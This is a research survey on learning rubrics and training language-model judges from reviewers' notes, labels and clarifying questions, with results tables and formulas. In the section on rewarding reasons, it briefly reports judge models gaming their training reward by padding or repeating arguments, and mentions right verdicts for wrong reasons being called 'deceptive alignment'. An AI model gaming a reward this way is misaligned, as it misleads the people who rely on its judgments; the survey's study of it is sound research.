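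The model then gets a document, one passage from it and the rubric, but not the reviewer's comment on that passage. It predicts the comment and names the criteria it used. In a separate step, a model compares the prediction with the real comment, scores the match from 0 to 10 and explains the score. Another step revises the rubric using all these comparisons, for example by adding a missing criterion, splitting one that is too broad or merging two that overlap. The cycle runs ten times. The researchers keep the rubric version that best predicts comments in the second part of the data and test it on the third.

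Suppose the shop's first rubric contains the criterion "object to deadlines that are not in the policy". One reply mentions a handling fee, and the reviewer has commented "we don't charge this". The rubric has no criterion about fees, so the model predicts a complaint about tone. After this prediction is compared with the reviewer's comment, the criterion is revised to cover any condition not in the policy.

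Two examples from the research proposals illustrate the scale. In one, the reviewer wrote that the methods were hard to judge because the student had not stated the research questions explicitly. The model predicted a request to state them, which scored 8. In the other, the reviewer wanted definitions of terms such as "cultural sensitivities", while the model asked more generally for context or limits that would make the questions answerable, which scored 5. The table gives the average for all nine tasks and the results for four of them.

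| | All nine tasks | Research proposals | Essays | Education | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 2.90 | 3.00 | 7.98 | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| First rubric | 4.66 | 3.21 | 8.54 | 3.96 | 2.43 |
| Revised, without linking each comment to the criteria used | 4.78 | 3.32 | 8.60 | 4.11 | 2.35 |
| Full method | 4.93 | 3.42 | 8.71 | 3.95 | 2.31 |

The first rubric accounted for 1.76 points of the total gain of 2.03, and ten rounds of revision added the other 0.27. In education and materials, the full method scored slightly below the first rubric. Both differences are smaller than the usual variation between runs, so the revisions probably had no real effect there. The materials task also had just 64 comments to learn from. Two medical tasks account for about three-fifths of what revision added across the nine tasks.

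People wrote the comments in only two of the tasks, research proposals and essays. In the other seven, a language model wrote comments based on an existing rubric, which the learning method had to recover. The full method improved on having no rubric by an average of 2.45 points in those seven tasks, but by only 0.42 for the research proposals and 0.73 for the essays. The essay scores had little room to rise because they started near 8, but the proposal scores started at 3. The small gain for proposals suggests that a real reviewer's standards are harder to recover than a rubric that a model used to write its comments.

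Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, gave all the scores and, in the main experiments, also wrote the predictions. A rubric still helped when DeepSeek v4 Pro and GPT-5.4 wrote the predictions for three of the tasks, so the gain does not come only from Gemini favoring its own style. Yoshida and colleagues say the scores still need checking against human judgment.

The reviewer can read and correct the finished rubric. For the research proposals, the first version had five criteria, including ones for faults such as uncited claims and overly broad research questions. The revised version had nine. One new criterion covers the fault of listing papers in a literature review without comparing them, and another lists things the reviewer had praised, such as well-formulated limitations.

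Such a rubric is still not a full rule. It was built to predict comments on passages the reviewer had already chosen to comment on, so the test doesn't show whether the rubric would also raise objections where she had none. All five criteria in the first version had the same weight, minus one point. The shop's rubric could predict every one of its reviewer's objections without showing whether a missing apology is enough to fail a reply. To find out, the team also has to test the rubric against her verdicts, including those on plenty of passing replies.

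### Applying a later rubric to old notes

Stored notes can also keep old labels useful when the rubric changes. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration. Crowdworkers read answers to questions about news articles and chose one of four labels: complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing all information. They explained their choices and listed the missing sentences. The dataset has about 12,600 judgments.

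The researchers wrote a more detailed rubric only after looking at these explanations. It starts at 100 points and deducts 5 to 30 for missing minor details and at least 40 for a missing major part. GPT-4 converted each label in the two middle categories, together with its explanation, into a score. If two people had both chosen "missing major" but named omissions of different importance, their labels could now get different scores.

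Three experts scored 145 of the judgments with the same rubric. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points with the rubric and by 12.9 without it. But giving every judgment the average score for its label came almost as close, at 8.4 points, so by this measure the individual explanations added very little. They helped mainly in ranking judgments that shared a label, which a fixed score per label can't do. GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 with the experts' among the "missing minor" judgments, but only 0.20 among the "missing major" ones, where the experts also barely agreed with one another.

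Agreement between the crowdworkers stayed about the same, with an average correlation of 0.33 before the conversion and 0.32 after it. Wadhwa and colleagues count this as a success because they did not want to remove real differences of opinion. It also means that the conversion uncovered little hidden agreement behind the different labels.

The shop could use the same approach if it replaced its pass/fail labels with a score that deducts 60 points for an invented claim and 10 for a missing apology. It could use its old notes to make a reasonable first estimate of the scores for past replies. The approach does not work for criteria the reviewers were not considering when they wrote the notes. If the new rubric also deducts points for jargon, a two-year-old note that does not mention jargon is no evidence that the reply had none.

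### MemAlign and the case for labels alone

A judge model can also use notes without a person writing the rubric first. *MemAlign*, from the data and AI company Databricks, presents a method for this. One of its examples is close to the refund reply. A customer complains to a company about a double charge, and its support chatbot correctly explains the cause and when the refund will arrive. An ordinary judge model passes the reply, but the company's expert fails it as too cold and wants it to open with reassurance.

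MemAlign stores what it takes from such feedback in two memories. Semantic memory holds general guidelines that a language model extracts from the expert's explanations, such as "open with reassurance when a customer reports a billing problem". Episodic memory holds individual examples, especially ones that the judge got wrong. For each new reply, the judge receives all the guidelines and the stored examples most similar to the reply (five by default). On a sample dataset, performance dropped when Databricks removed either memory.

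A developer can read the guidelines and delete feedback that no longer applies, along with what the judge learned from it. MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, the documentation for the open-source version, describes a command for deleting feedback this way. Soft prompt tuning, which stores a labeling policy as lists of numbers, doesn't allow this. Readable guidelines can still be wrong. A model given only one note, about a double charge, might write "always begin with an apology", and the judge would then fail a good answer about opening hours. The team should compare every new guideline with the reviewer's existing labels before using it.

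Databricks also compared feedback given as labels alone, notes alone and both together. Notes did slightly better than labels with five or fewer examples. The gap narrowed with more examples, and Databricks concluded that labels alone could be enough for a team that has more than a handful. The MLflow software reflects this by requiring labels and only recommending written reasons.

Databricks tested its own method on one sample dataset with one model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the early lead and its later decline may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result weakens the argument that a good judge model needs notes. In the same post, Databricks argues that one comment can state a rule that would take dozens of contrasting examples to teach. If that were typical, five notes should have beaten five labels by a wide margin. The comparison also counted examples rather than reviewers' time, which favors notes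 because they take longer to produce.

The test did not cover the case where labels are weakest. Its only criterion was whether an answer correctly interpreted a particular industry's technical terms. The judge presumably had that criterion in its instructions from the start, so the labels only had to show how strictly to apply it. The new items also came from the same dataset as the examples.

A team with limited reviewing time could therefore collect just the labels for most replies and make the full record only for failed replies with several faults.

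## Training judge models on reviewers' written reasons

Databricks added a few notes to a judge's instructions without changing the model. A developer with thousands of notes can also train the judge on them. In 2026, several research groups tested whether this works better than training on labels alone. They mostly used HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators wrote feedback alongside their preferences.

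The judges in these tests write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. In the usual training, a judge attempts each pair several times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The content of the critique doesn't affect the reward.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

A judge model that chooses between two options can easily be right for a poor reason. If it finds the deciding fault in 60 percent of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right on about 80 percent of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are much rarer on math problems, where the answer could be almost any number.

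Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges get HelpSteer3 pairs right with a flawed critique. Their figures are values of

$$P(\text{flawed critique} \mid \text{correct verdict}),$$

the share of a judge's correct verdicts that came with a flawed critique. It was 26.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 percent for a version of RM-R1, a small model built for judging. Gemini chose the right answer on about 82 percent of HelpSteer3 pairs, so right verdicts with flawed critiques made up about 21 percent of all its verdicts. On a set of 500 math problems, models very rarely reached the right answer through an invalid solution.

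In one example, a judge model compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It rated both as accurate and chose the first as better organized. The human reviewer also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

"Flawed" here means that the critique overlaps too little with the human note. A language model picks out the key arguments in each, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves, and counts how many match. If the note has $h$ key arguments, the critique has $g$, and $m$ of them match, the overlap is

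$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{h+g}.$$

A critique with an overlap of 0.5 or less counts as flawed. This can be harsh, because if the reviewer's note identifies a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, the comparison ignores everything else in the note. Suppose a reviewer rejects the refund reply for its invented deadline, and a judge's key arguments are the deadline, the missing apology and the length. The overlap is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5, so the critique counts as flawed even though it found the error that led the reviewer to reject the reply.

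To check the measure, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 45 when it compared the critiques with the human notes, but on only 36 when it judged the critiques directly. The cheaper GPT-5 mini agreed on 42 with the notes and 24 without them. The notes make it much easier to check a critique automatically. If Gemini's four errors with the notes were all good critiques that it marked as flawed, such errors could account for about 8 of the 26 points in Gemini's own figure.

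### Counting the human reasons that a judge recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a finer measure, rationale consistency, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They had GPT-5 split the human notes for 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into single reasons, and kept pairs with three to seven reasons. Each judge listed five reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another model then matched the two lists and scored each match from 0 to 1, with partial credit for incomplete reasons and none for vague ones. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so a broad complaint could not be credited more than once.

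If pair $k$ has $h_k$ human reasons and the best possible matching has a total score of $S_k$, then over $N$ pairs

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{h_k}.$$

In one pair, the user wanted advertisements for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress" with a "count limit 100". Answer A gave four slogans with hashtags, and Answer B gave three labelled options under a heading that described them as under 100 characters. The human reviewers preferred B, as did OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini.

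| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never mentions the name "Tips" | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | missed | missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing "in advance" | missed | found |

The judge o3-mini praised B's emojis, its labels and its heading about the limit, but did not check whether A was too long. It recovered none of the four human reasons, while o3 recovered three.

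Across all the pairs, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower than o3's, although the two models were about equally accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues call reaching the right verdict for a wrong reason "deceptive alignment". The best of the 19 models they tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

It is hard to say how low 0.4 is without knowing what share of one reviewer's reasons another reviewer would recover. The LiveNLI annotators often gave different kinds of reasons for the same label, so a second person would probably also score well below 1. The limit of five reasons also caps the score at 5/7, or about 0.71, for pairs with seven human reasons.

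Even a perfect score would not show which rule the reviewers used. The last reason in the table counts against B, the answer the reviewers preferred. A judge could find all four faults without identifying whether B won because it had fewer of them or because the missing name was serious enough to decide the verdict alone.

### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained judges with a reward that multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

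$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}, \qquad R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k} \frac{m_k}{k}.$$

The verdict score is 1 or 0. The sum covers each position $k$ in the judge's list whose reason matches a human one, and $m_k$ is the number of matches in the first $k$ positions. With four human reasons, a judge whose first, second and fourth reasons match gets (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.69. If its third, fourth and fifth match instead, it gets 0.36, so the formula rewards putting the important reasons first.

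A right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing under this formula. Wang, Wang and colleagues give any right verdict 1 point, plus a bonus if the critique overlaps enough with the note. A critique like o3-mini's would therefore earn 0 from the first team and 1 from the second. Both teams give a wrong verdict 0, however good the critique is.

The first team compared its reward with a reward for verdicts alone, keeping the rest of the training the same. It tested the judges on RM-Bench, which has pairs of responses with subtle differences and misleading style, and JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and code.

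| Model | Rewarded for | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Training on verdicts alone also made the critiques worse. On HelpSteer3, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 with verdicts alone but rose to 0.37 with the combined reward. On creative writing, a new field with notes from different annotators, it fell from 0.24 to 0.17 with verdicts alone and ended at 0.25 with the combined reward, so the notes mainly prevented a decline there.

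When a judge was trained on verdicts alone, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. With the combined reward, that share fell below 1 percent. The two judges earned almost the same verdict rewards throughout training, so scoring their verdicts against the labels did not reveal that their critiques were diverging.

Rewarding only the reasons didn't work either, because the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own critique. Judges also learn to exploit rewards for reasons. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded the share of human arguments that a critique recovered, their judge wrote far too many arguments. They switched to $F_1$, which penalizes extra arguments, but after long training the judge kept repeating the same argument. They then scored any critique that repeated itself zero. The first team's formula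 has a similar weakness, since it doesn't penalize reasons added at the end of the list, and the limit of five did not apply during training.

The better judges were also more useful for training chatbots. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained the same language model separately with two of their judges. On a creative-writing benchmark, the model scored 69.1 percent with the judge that had learned from reasons and 62.0 percent with the one that had learned from verdicts alone.

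### Using notes on pairs that have none

Most preference datasets contain no notes, so Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the reward a critique would have earned if there had been a note to compare it with. Its inputs are the question, both answers and the judge's critique. The researchers trained it on the pairs with notes, where they could calculate the true reward, and used its predictions as the bonus for reasons on the other pairs.

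The researchers kept updating the predictor throughout the judge's training, because a predictor that stopped learning before then became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. Without a predictor, they could give the bonus only on pairs with notes, and this did worse than ignoring the notes. They suspect the two kinds of reward worked against each other.

The paper's largest test combined about 36,000 HelpSteer3 pairs that had notes with 128,000 pairs from other sources that had only labels. Rewarding a 7-billion-parameter judge for its reasons improved its scores on all seven benchmarks and raised its average from 61.6 to 63.4 percent, a gain of 1.9 points. The paper reports the higher average as 64.8, a gain of 3.2 points, but that is not the average of the seven scores it lists.

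In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested both teams' rewards on different models. They had 12,000 pairs with notes and 48,000 with labels only. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Overlap with notes, plus a predictor | 60,000 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
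| Checklists based on notes | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Rationale consistency requires notes, so that judge learned from only 12,000 pairs, a fifth of the total. Its accuracy still matched that of training on verdicts alone for one model and came within a point for the other. The notes may have made up for the 48,000 missing labels, or those labels may have added little. Training a judge on only the verdicts for the same 12,000 pairs would have shown which. The method with a predictor used all the pairs and made no clear difference to accuracy, which rose 0.3 points for one model and fell 0.2 for the other.

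The last row is Li and colleagues' own method. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned each human note into a checklist of points that a good critique of that pair should make. A smaller model learned to write such checklists without seeing a note, so that it could also produce them for the other 48,000 pairs. A third model marked each point as correct, missing or wrong in the judge's critique. If $m$ points are correct, $u$ are missing and $e$ are wrong, the critique scores

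$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e},$$

so a wrong point costs more than a missing one. The judge gets this score as a bonus for a right verdict.

The checklists also help when all of the judge's attempts at a pair end in the wrong verdict. The judge is then shown the checklist and which points it missed or got wrong, but not the right verdict, and tries again. If the new attempt reaches the right verdict, it is added to the judge's training data.

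This method beat training on verdicts alone by 3.3 points for Qwen and 2.9 for Gemma. Without the bonus for reasons, Gemma's average fell by 2.2 points, and the share of its correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques rose from 17 to 26 percent. In another test on Qwen, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 labels and increased the number of pairs with notes from 0 to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Accuracy and critique quality both improved as they added notes.

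That test is the most direct evidence here that notes add something labels don't, because the labels stayed the same. But some of the improvement may have come from Qwen3.7-Max, which had to analyze the answers to turn short notes into checklists. Each team also found that its own method worked best, and the first two methods' gains shrank or disappeared when a competing team tested those methods.

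### Learning from a copy that has read the note

A reward reduces a whole note to one number. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the note's wording more directly. The judge writes a critique and a verdict without seeing the note. A copy of the same model is given both the note and the judge's text, and at each point in the text it computes how likely each possible next word is. Training then moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from itself.

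If $s_t$ stands for the pair and the judge's text up to point $t$, $z$ for the note and $\pi$ for the model's probabilities, the training reduces

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. During training, the judge gets feedback on every word, including those that name its criteria. After training, it works without notes.

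In one example, a reviewer wrote that the better explanation of some program code "correctly includes" certain things. Just before naming its first criterion, the judge spread its probability over several options, while the copy given the note put 97 percent on "Correctness". In another example, the judge gave "Originality" a probability of 83 percent as a criterion for a story. The reviewer had stressed verifiable facts, and the copy given that note spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

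Passages that named or defined criteria made up 17 percent of the judges' text but accounted for 44 percent of the total difference between judge and copy. The notes therefore disproportionately affected which criteria the judges chose.

Hong, Yu and colleagues suspected that the judge would just memorize particular words at points where the note made the copy much more certain, so they left out the 70 percent of points where certainty rose most and trained on the rest. With the larger of their two models, this raised average accuracy on RM-Bench and another benchmark, RewardBench 2, from 80.2 to 82.5 percent. The table compares this version with training on verdicts alone.

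| Category | 4B, verdicts | 4B, notes | 30B, verdicts | 30B, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 68.9% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| Factuality | 62.7% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 79.2% |
| Focus | 75.8% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| Code | 73.8% | 75.9% | 79.7% | 80.1% |
| Math (RM-Bench) | 94.0% | 94.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Math (RewardBench 2) | 86.3% | 84.2% | 87.4% | 84.2% |

The first three categories, where the notes added 2 to 9 points, are the ones that Hong, Yu and colleagues call subjective. Factuality fits among them because the judge has to recognize that accuracy matters more than a persuasive style. In code and math, the criterion is usually obvious and the difficulty is in applying it. The notes brought no clear gain there, and both models did worse on one math test.

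We would expect this pattern if labels underdetermine the rule behind a verdict. When a reviewer chooses between two solutions to an equation, correctness almost certainly decided the choice, so a note adds little. A choice between two friendly, well-written replies could have many explanations, and a note can rule out most of them.

Part of the gain might instead come from how often the judge gets feedback, because one kind of training gives feedback on every word and the other gives a single reward for the whole attempt. To test whether the content of the feedback mattered, Hong, Yu and colleagues replaced the notes with rubrics that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each pair. The rubrics were almost eight times as long as the notes, but the smaller judge's average accuracy fell from 79.0 to 77.7 percent. The short human notes may have worked better because they named only the reasons that decided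 the preference. Training another judge with the notes shuffled among the pairs would show how much of the gain depends on their content.

The researchers found that 918 of 1,553 HelpSteer3 validation pairs were exact copies of training pairs. They removed the copies and tested their judges on other benchmarks. The other teams also trained on HelpSteer3, so any of their results on its validation set could partly reflect memorization. Their results on outside benchmarks such as RM-Bench and JudgeBench are more reliable.

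### When a different reason is also a good one

Rewards based on matching penalize a critique for any difference from the human note, even though the note can omit good reasons. VariErr's annotators accepted most of one another's explanations, and a judge model's explanation could be equally acceptable even if it differs from the note.

The lists used for rationale consistency leave out even some of the reasons that reviewers wrote. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only concrete faults and to drop vague remarks and conflicting statements. In an item about the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, three reviewers compared two answers, and one reviewer praised an answer for naming the right politician. The final list omits that remark because it conflicted with another comment. A judge that gave the same reason would get no credit for it, and the list does not show that the reviewers disagreed.

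The advertisement example has a similar problem. The user's "count limit 100" does not specify whether it means characters or words. Answer A contains about 65 words, so a judge that read the limit as 100 words would correctly find that A met it. That judge would miss one of the four human reasons because it interpreted the request differently, not because it failed to check the limit.

A judge model can also match the reviewer's note without judging soundly. It could learn to prefer the longer answer, then write the reasons reviewers usually give, which rarely include length, and still earn both parts of the reward. To test for this, a developer can correct the fault described in the critique, keep the answer the same length, and check whether the verdict changes.

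Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, evaluate critiques without using notes. They check whether the text of the answers supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. They also check whether the critique covers the important issues, comparing it against a list of issues from a model that hasn't seen the critique. Finally, they check whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

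For this last check, the method assumes the worst about anything the critique leaves open. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6, tone 0.3 and length 0.1, and a critique establishes only that reply A is far more accurate than reply B. Even if B is better in tone and length, A still leads by 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the critique justifies choosing A. If the critique established only that A had the better tone, it would not justify choosing A, because B could lead by 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.4.

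The researchers trained two models with these scores and compared them with models trained only on verdicts from the same data source. Qwen3-8B improved from 73.5 to 76.2 percent on RM-Bench and from 48.3 to 52.0 percent on JudgeBench, where a judge had to be right whichever answer came first. Llama 3.1 8B improved by similar amounts. Li and colleagues obtained gains of about this size with notes, although the models and benchmarks differ. Some of the benefit that the other teams attribute to human notes may therefore come from making the judge argue more carefully. *RationalRewards* (2026) also uses no human notes. It has a model write reasons to fit preference labels, but these reasons contain no new information about the reviewer.

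The method of Sun and colleagues is limited in a different way, because it needs the weights as input. It can check whether a critique justifies a verdict under a given rule, but not whether the reviewer uses that rule. A shop that does not know how much weight its reviewer gives to apologies would have to guess before using the method.

Whether a judge is at fault for giving a different reason from the reviewer's therefore depends on what the judge is for. If the shop wants sound arguments about refund replies, the missing apology is a valid criticism, even if the reviewer's note mentions only the invented deadline. If the shop wants to predict the reviewer's verdicts, the same criticism may be a mistake, because the judge might fail accurate replies that she would pass. Her note doesn't show whether she would pass an accurate reply with no apology, so the shop would need her verdict on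 one to find out.

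## Clarifying questions compared with notes and edits

To get that verdict, the shop can write an accurate reply with no apology for the reviewer to judge. It could also ask her whether such replies should fail, or give her a draft rubric to correct. These methods take different amounts of her time, and researchers have begun to compare what each one recovers of a reviewer's rule.

### Letting a model ask the questions

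Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences and then predict their judgments from the conversation. They called this method generative active task elicitation (GATE) and tried three styles of question.

| Style | Example from the study | Equivalent for the refund reply |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | What hobbies do you enjoy, and why? | What makes a refund reply bad enough to fail? |
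| Yes/no question | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? | Do you fail replies that don't apologize? |
| Invented case | Would you read this (made-up) article on fusion cuisine? | Would you pass this short, accurate reply with no apology? |

The study covered three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes on one method and then judged new cases. For comparison, some wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences instead of answering questions. In the article task, two more groups labeled existing articles, chosen at random or to cover a range of topics.

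For each new case, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes, and its score was the probability it had assigned to the person's actual answer. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.2 if the person said no. By this measure, questioning beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the researchers also counted how quickly the score rose. Yes/no questions did better than paragraphs in all three subjects, though the bread task had too few participants for a firm result. In the article task, questioning also did significantly better than labeling existing articles, and open questions did best.

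Participants rated answering questions as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and usually less demanding, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no.

Participants could answer any question at any length, so they often gave both a label and a note when asked about an invented case. One person, asked about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed one's family, replied that this would probably be fine, but that stealing to get back at the corporation would not. A plain "yes" would have left out the motive, which was part of that person's rule.

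*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) adds a step that would suit an organization with a written rubric. A model reads example scenarios without their correct answers and asks the user questions. It stops asking when it has enough information or reaches a message limit, then turns the replies into rules.

### Borderline cases that people don't think of

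A model can find questions that the reviewer would not think to answer unprompted, partly because people describe the cases they have in mind, and those often don't include the difficult ones.

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people without programming experience built filters for YouTube comments. Each person spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labeling examples, writing keyword rules and describing the unwanted comments to a language model. The descriptions worked best, with an F1 score 0.14 higher than labeling and 0.11 higher than keyword rules. (F1 balances wrongly removed comments against missed ones, and 1 is perfect.) But the descriptions reached 95 percent of their best F1 within five minutes on average and then improved little. People kept adding new kinds of unwanted comments and seldom worked out the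 exceptions.

Labeling was the least demanding method, and participants found it easiest when they had a strong intuition they couldn't yet define. Some had doubts, though. One asked what would happen if all the comments they removed "happened to have [the word] Texas". This is the problem of faults that always occur together. Another had a criterion against calls for violence but couldn't find comments to label that would express it.

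*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps a person define a category of images, such as "healthy food". The tool uses a model to find borderline images and shows them in batches that each raise one question, such as whether a salad with a creamy dressing still counts. The person labels the images and can comment on them. A model then drafts several new definitions, and the tool keeps the one that best matches all the person's labels so far.

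Nine people used the tool for one category and searched for borderline images themselves for another, spending about 45 minutes on each. On their own, they ran an average of 7.3 searches and often kept to one kind of doubtful case. One participant kept looking for healthy food combined with fried food. Another said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions."

With the tool, average F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.58 for healthy food and from 0.48 to 0.59 for "paid to play", a category of misleading advertisements. For people who searched on their own, it fell from 0.82 to 0.79 for healthy food and rose from 0.43 to 0.51 for "paid to play". The groups had only four or five people each, and the group that started at 0.82 had a definition the model already applied well. The evidence that people found the tool easier is stronger, because everyone used both methods. They rated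 the effort at 3.1 with the tool and 4.7 without it.

### Choosing cases by disagreement between models

A shop with thousands of stored replies needs a cheap way to pick the ones worth asking about. It can have several models apply the current rubric and look for replies on which they disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, measured this with normalized vote entropy:

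$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}.$$

Here $u$ is the item, $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$, and $n$ is the number of models. This is the entropy used earlier to choose a question, with the models' votes in place of the team's probabilities. With six models, $D$ is 0 if all agree, 0.25 if one dissents, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if each chooses a different label. A shop that uses only "pass" and "fail" would never get a score above 0.39.

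There is good evidence that models disagree on items that people find hard. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated 14 text-labeling tasks from political science with 13 models and three human coders. They measured disagreement among the models with a score that is 0 when the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven tasks with the most human agreement, the score averaged 0.075 on texts where the three people agreed and 0.250 on texts where they didn't. The pattern was nearly the same in the other seven tasks.

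For one of these tasks, Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and exclusions. Agreement between the three people, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. This gain is large, but the coders were the researchers themselves, who had developed the new codebook and were labeling the same texts again. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions, so a team should check that its models can follow a rubric before treating their disagreement as a sign of ambiguity.

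Disagreement between the models can't separate faults that always occur together. If every stored reply with an invented claim also lacks an apology, all six models may fail those replies for different reasons, which gives a vote entropy of 0.

### Six questions about one label

He, Zhou and colleagues tested how to handle the difficult cases once the models have found them. Their study was part of a project to label what tutors do in online mathematics lessons. Two education experts had defined 29 tutoring moves, such as giving a hint or praising a result, and used "none" when no move applied. They wrote an initial codebook, then revised it over six months of labeling and discussing disagreements.

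For the experiment, the researchers went back to the initial codebook. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 tutor utterances that the experts had never seen. The researchers then compared three ways for the experts to help GPT-5.6 Sol revise the codebook:

- Editing: the model rewrites the codebook entries, and the experts accept, reject or change its wording.
- Answering questions: the model asks about the distinctions that seem unclear, and then revises the entries using the answers.
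- Labeling with notes: the experts label disputed utterances and explain each choice, and the model revises the entries using the labels and notes.

The model first read the codebook entry for a label, the entries for the main competing labels, and up to 30 disputed utterances with the six models' reasons. It described the decisions that the label's entry left open, without deciding which models were right. It then wrote six questions, one of each type below. The examples show how the shop might use the same types to clarify "fail".

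| Question type | What it asks about | Example for the refund reply |
|---|---|---|
| Core behavior | What the label fundamentally means | What does a failing reply do to the customer, however it is worded? |
| Necessary condition | What must be present | Can a reply fail if everything it says about refunds is true? |
| Exclusion | What looks similar but doesn't count | Which faults, such as a missing apology, are never enough to fail a reply? |
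| Boundary | Where a neighboring label begins | An accurate reply is both cold and long. Is it a weak pass or a fail? |
| Scope | How to treat an item that does several things | Does one invented deadline fail a reply whose other four paragraphs are correct? |
| Edge case | Unusual cases the entry does not settle | The chatbot writes "I think the limit is 14 days, but please check". Does it still fail? |

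Using one question of each type prevents the model from generating four questions about the most obvious boundary and none about what the label means. For a pass/fail verdict, the necessary-condition and exclusion questions are especially useful because their answers identify which faults are enough to decide it.

### Accuracy after edits, answers and notes

The same six models applied each finished codebook to 4,032 utterances that the experts had labeled during their six months of work. The researchers combined the models' labels in eight ways and averaged the accuracy across the eight.

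| Codebook | Entries open to revision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial codebook | 0 | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | 30 | 53.1% |
| Edited by experts, other entries unchanged | 12 | 52.0% |
| Edited by experts, other entries revised by the model | 30 | 53.7% |
| Answers plus disputed utterances | 12 | 55.2% |
| Answers only | 12 | 56.2% |
| Answers plus descriptions of the ambiguities | 12 | 58.0% |
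| The same, also revising other labels the answers mention | 25 | 60.5% |
| Labels with notes | 24 | 64.9% |
| Experts' own codebook after six months | 30 | 57.8% |

The model could find disputed distinctions without help, but its revisions did not improve accuracy. It had no information about which side of a boundary the experts would choose. In an earlier trial, the researchers had pairs of GPT-4o agents debate 336 utterances on which the two experts had initially disagreed, with each agent starting from one expert's label. The agents reached the experts' eventual decision about half the time. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, picking one of the two at random would have been about as accurate.

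Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found the same weakness in rubrics for judge models. They had a model rewrite the clauses that five judges disagreed on most, without showing it any human labels. On a set of news summaries, the rewrite led the judges toward a shared reading of the rubric, and agreement between them rose by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

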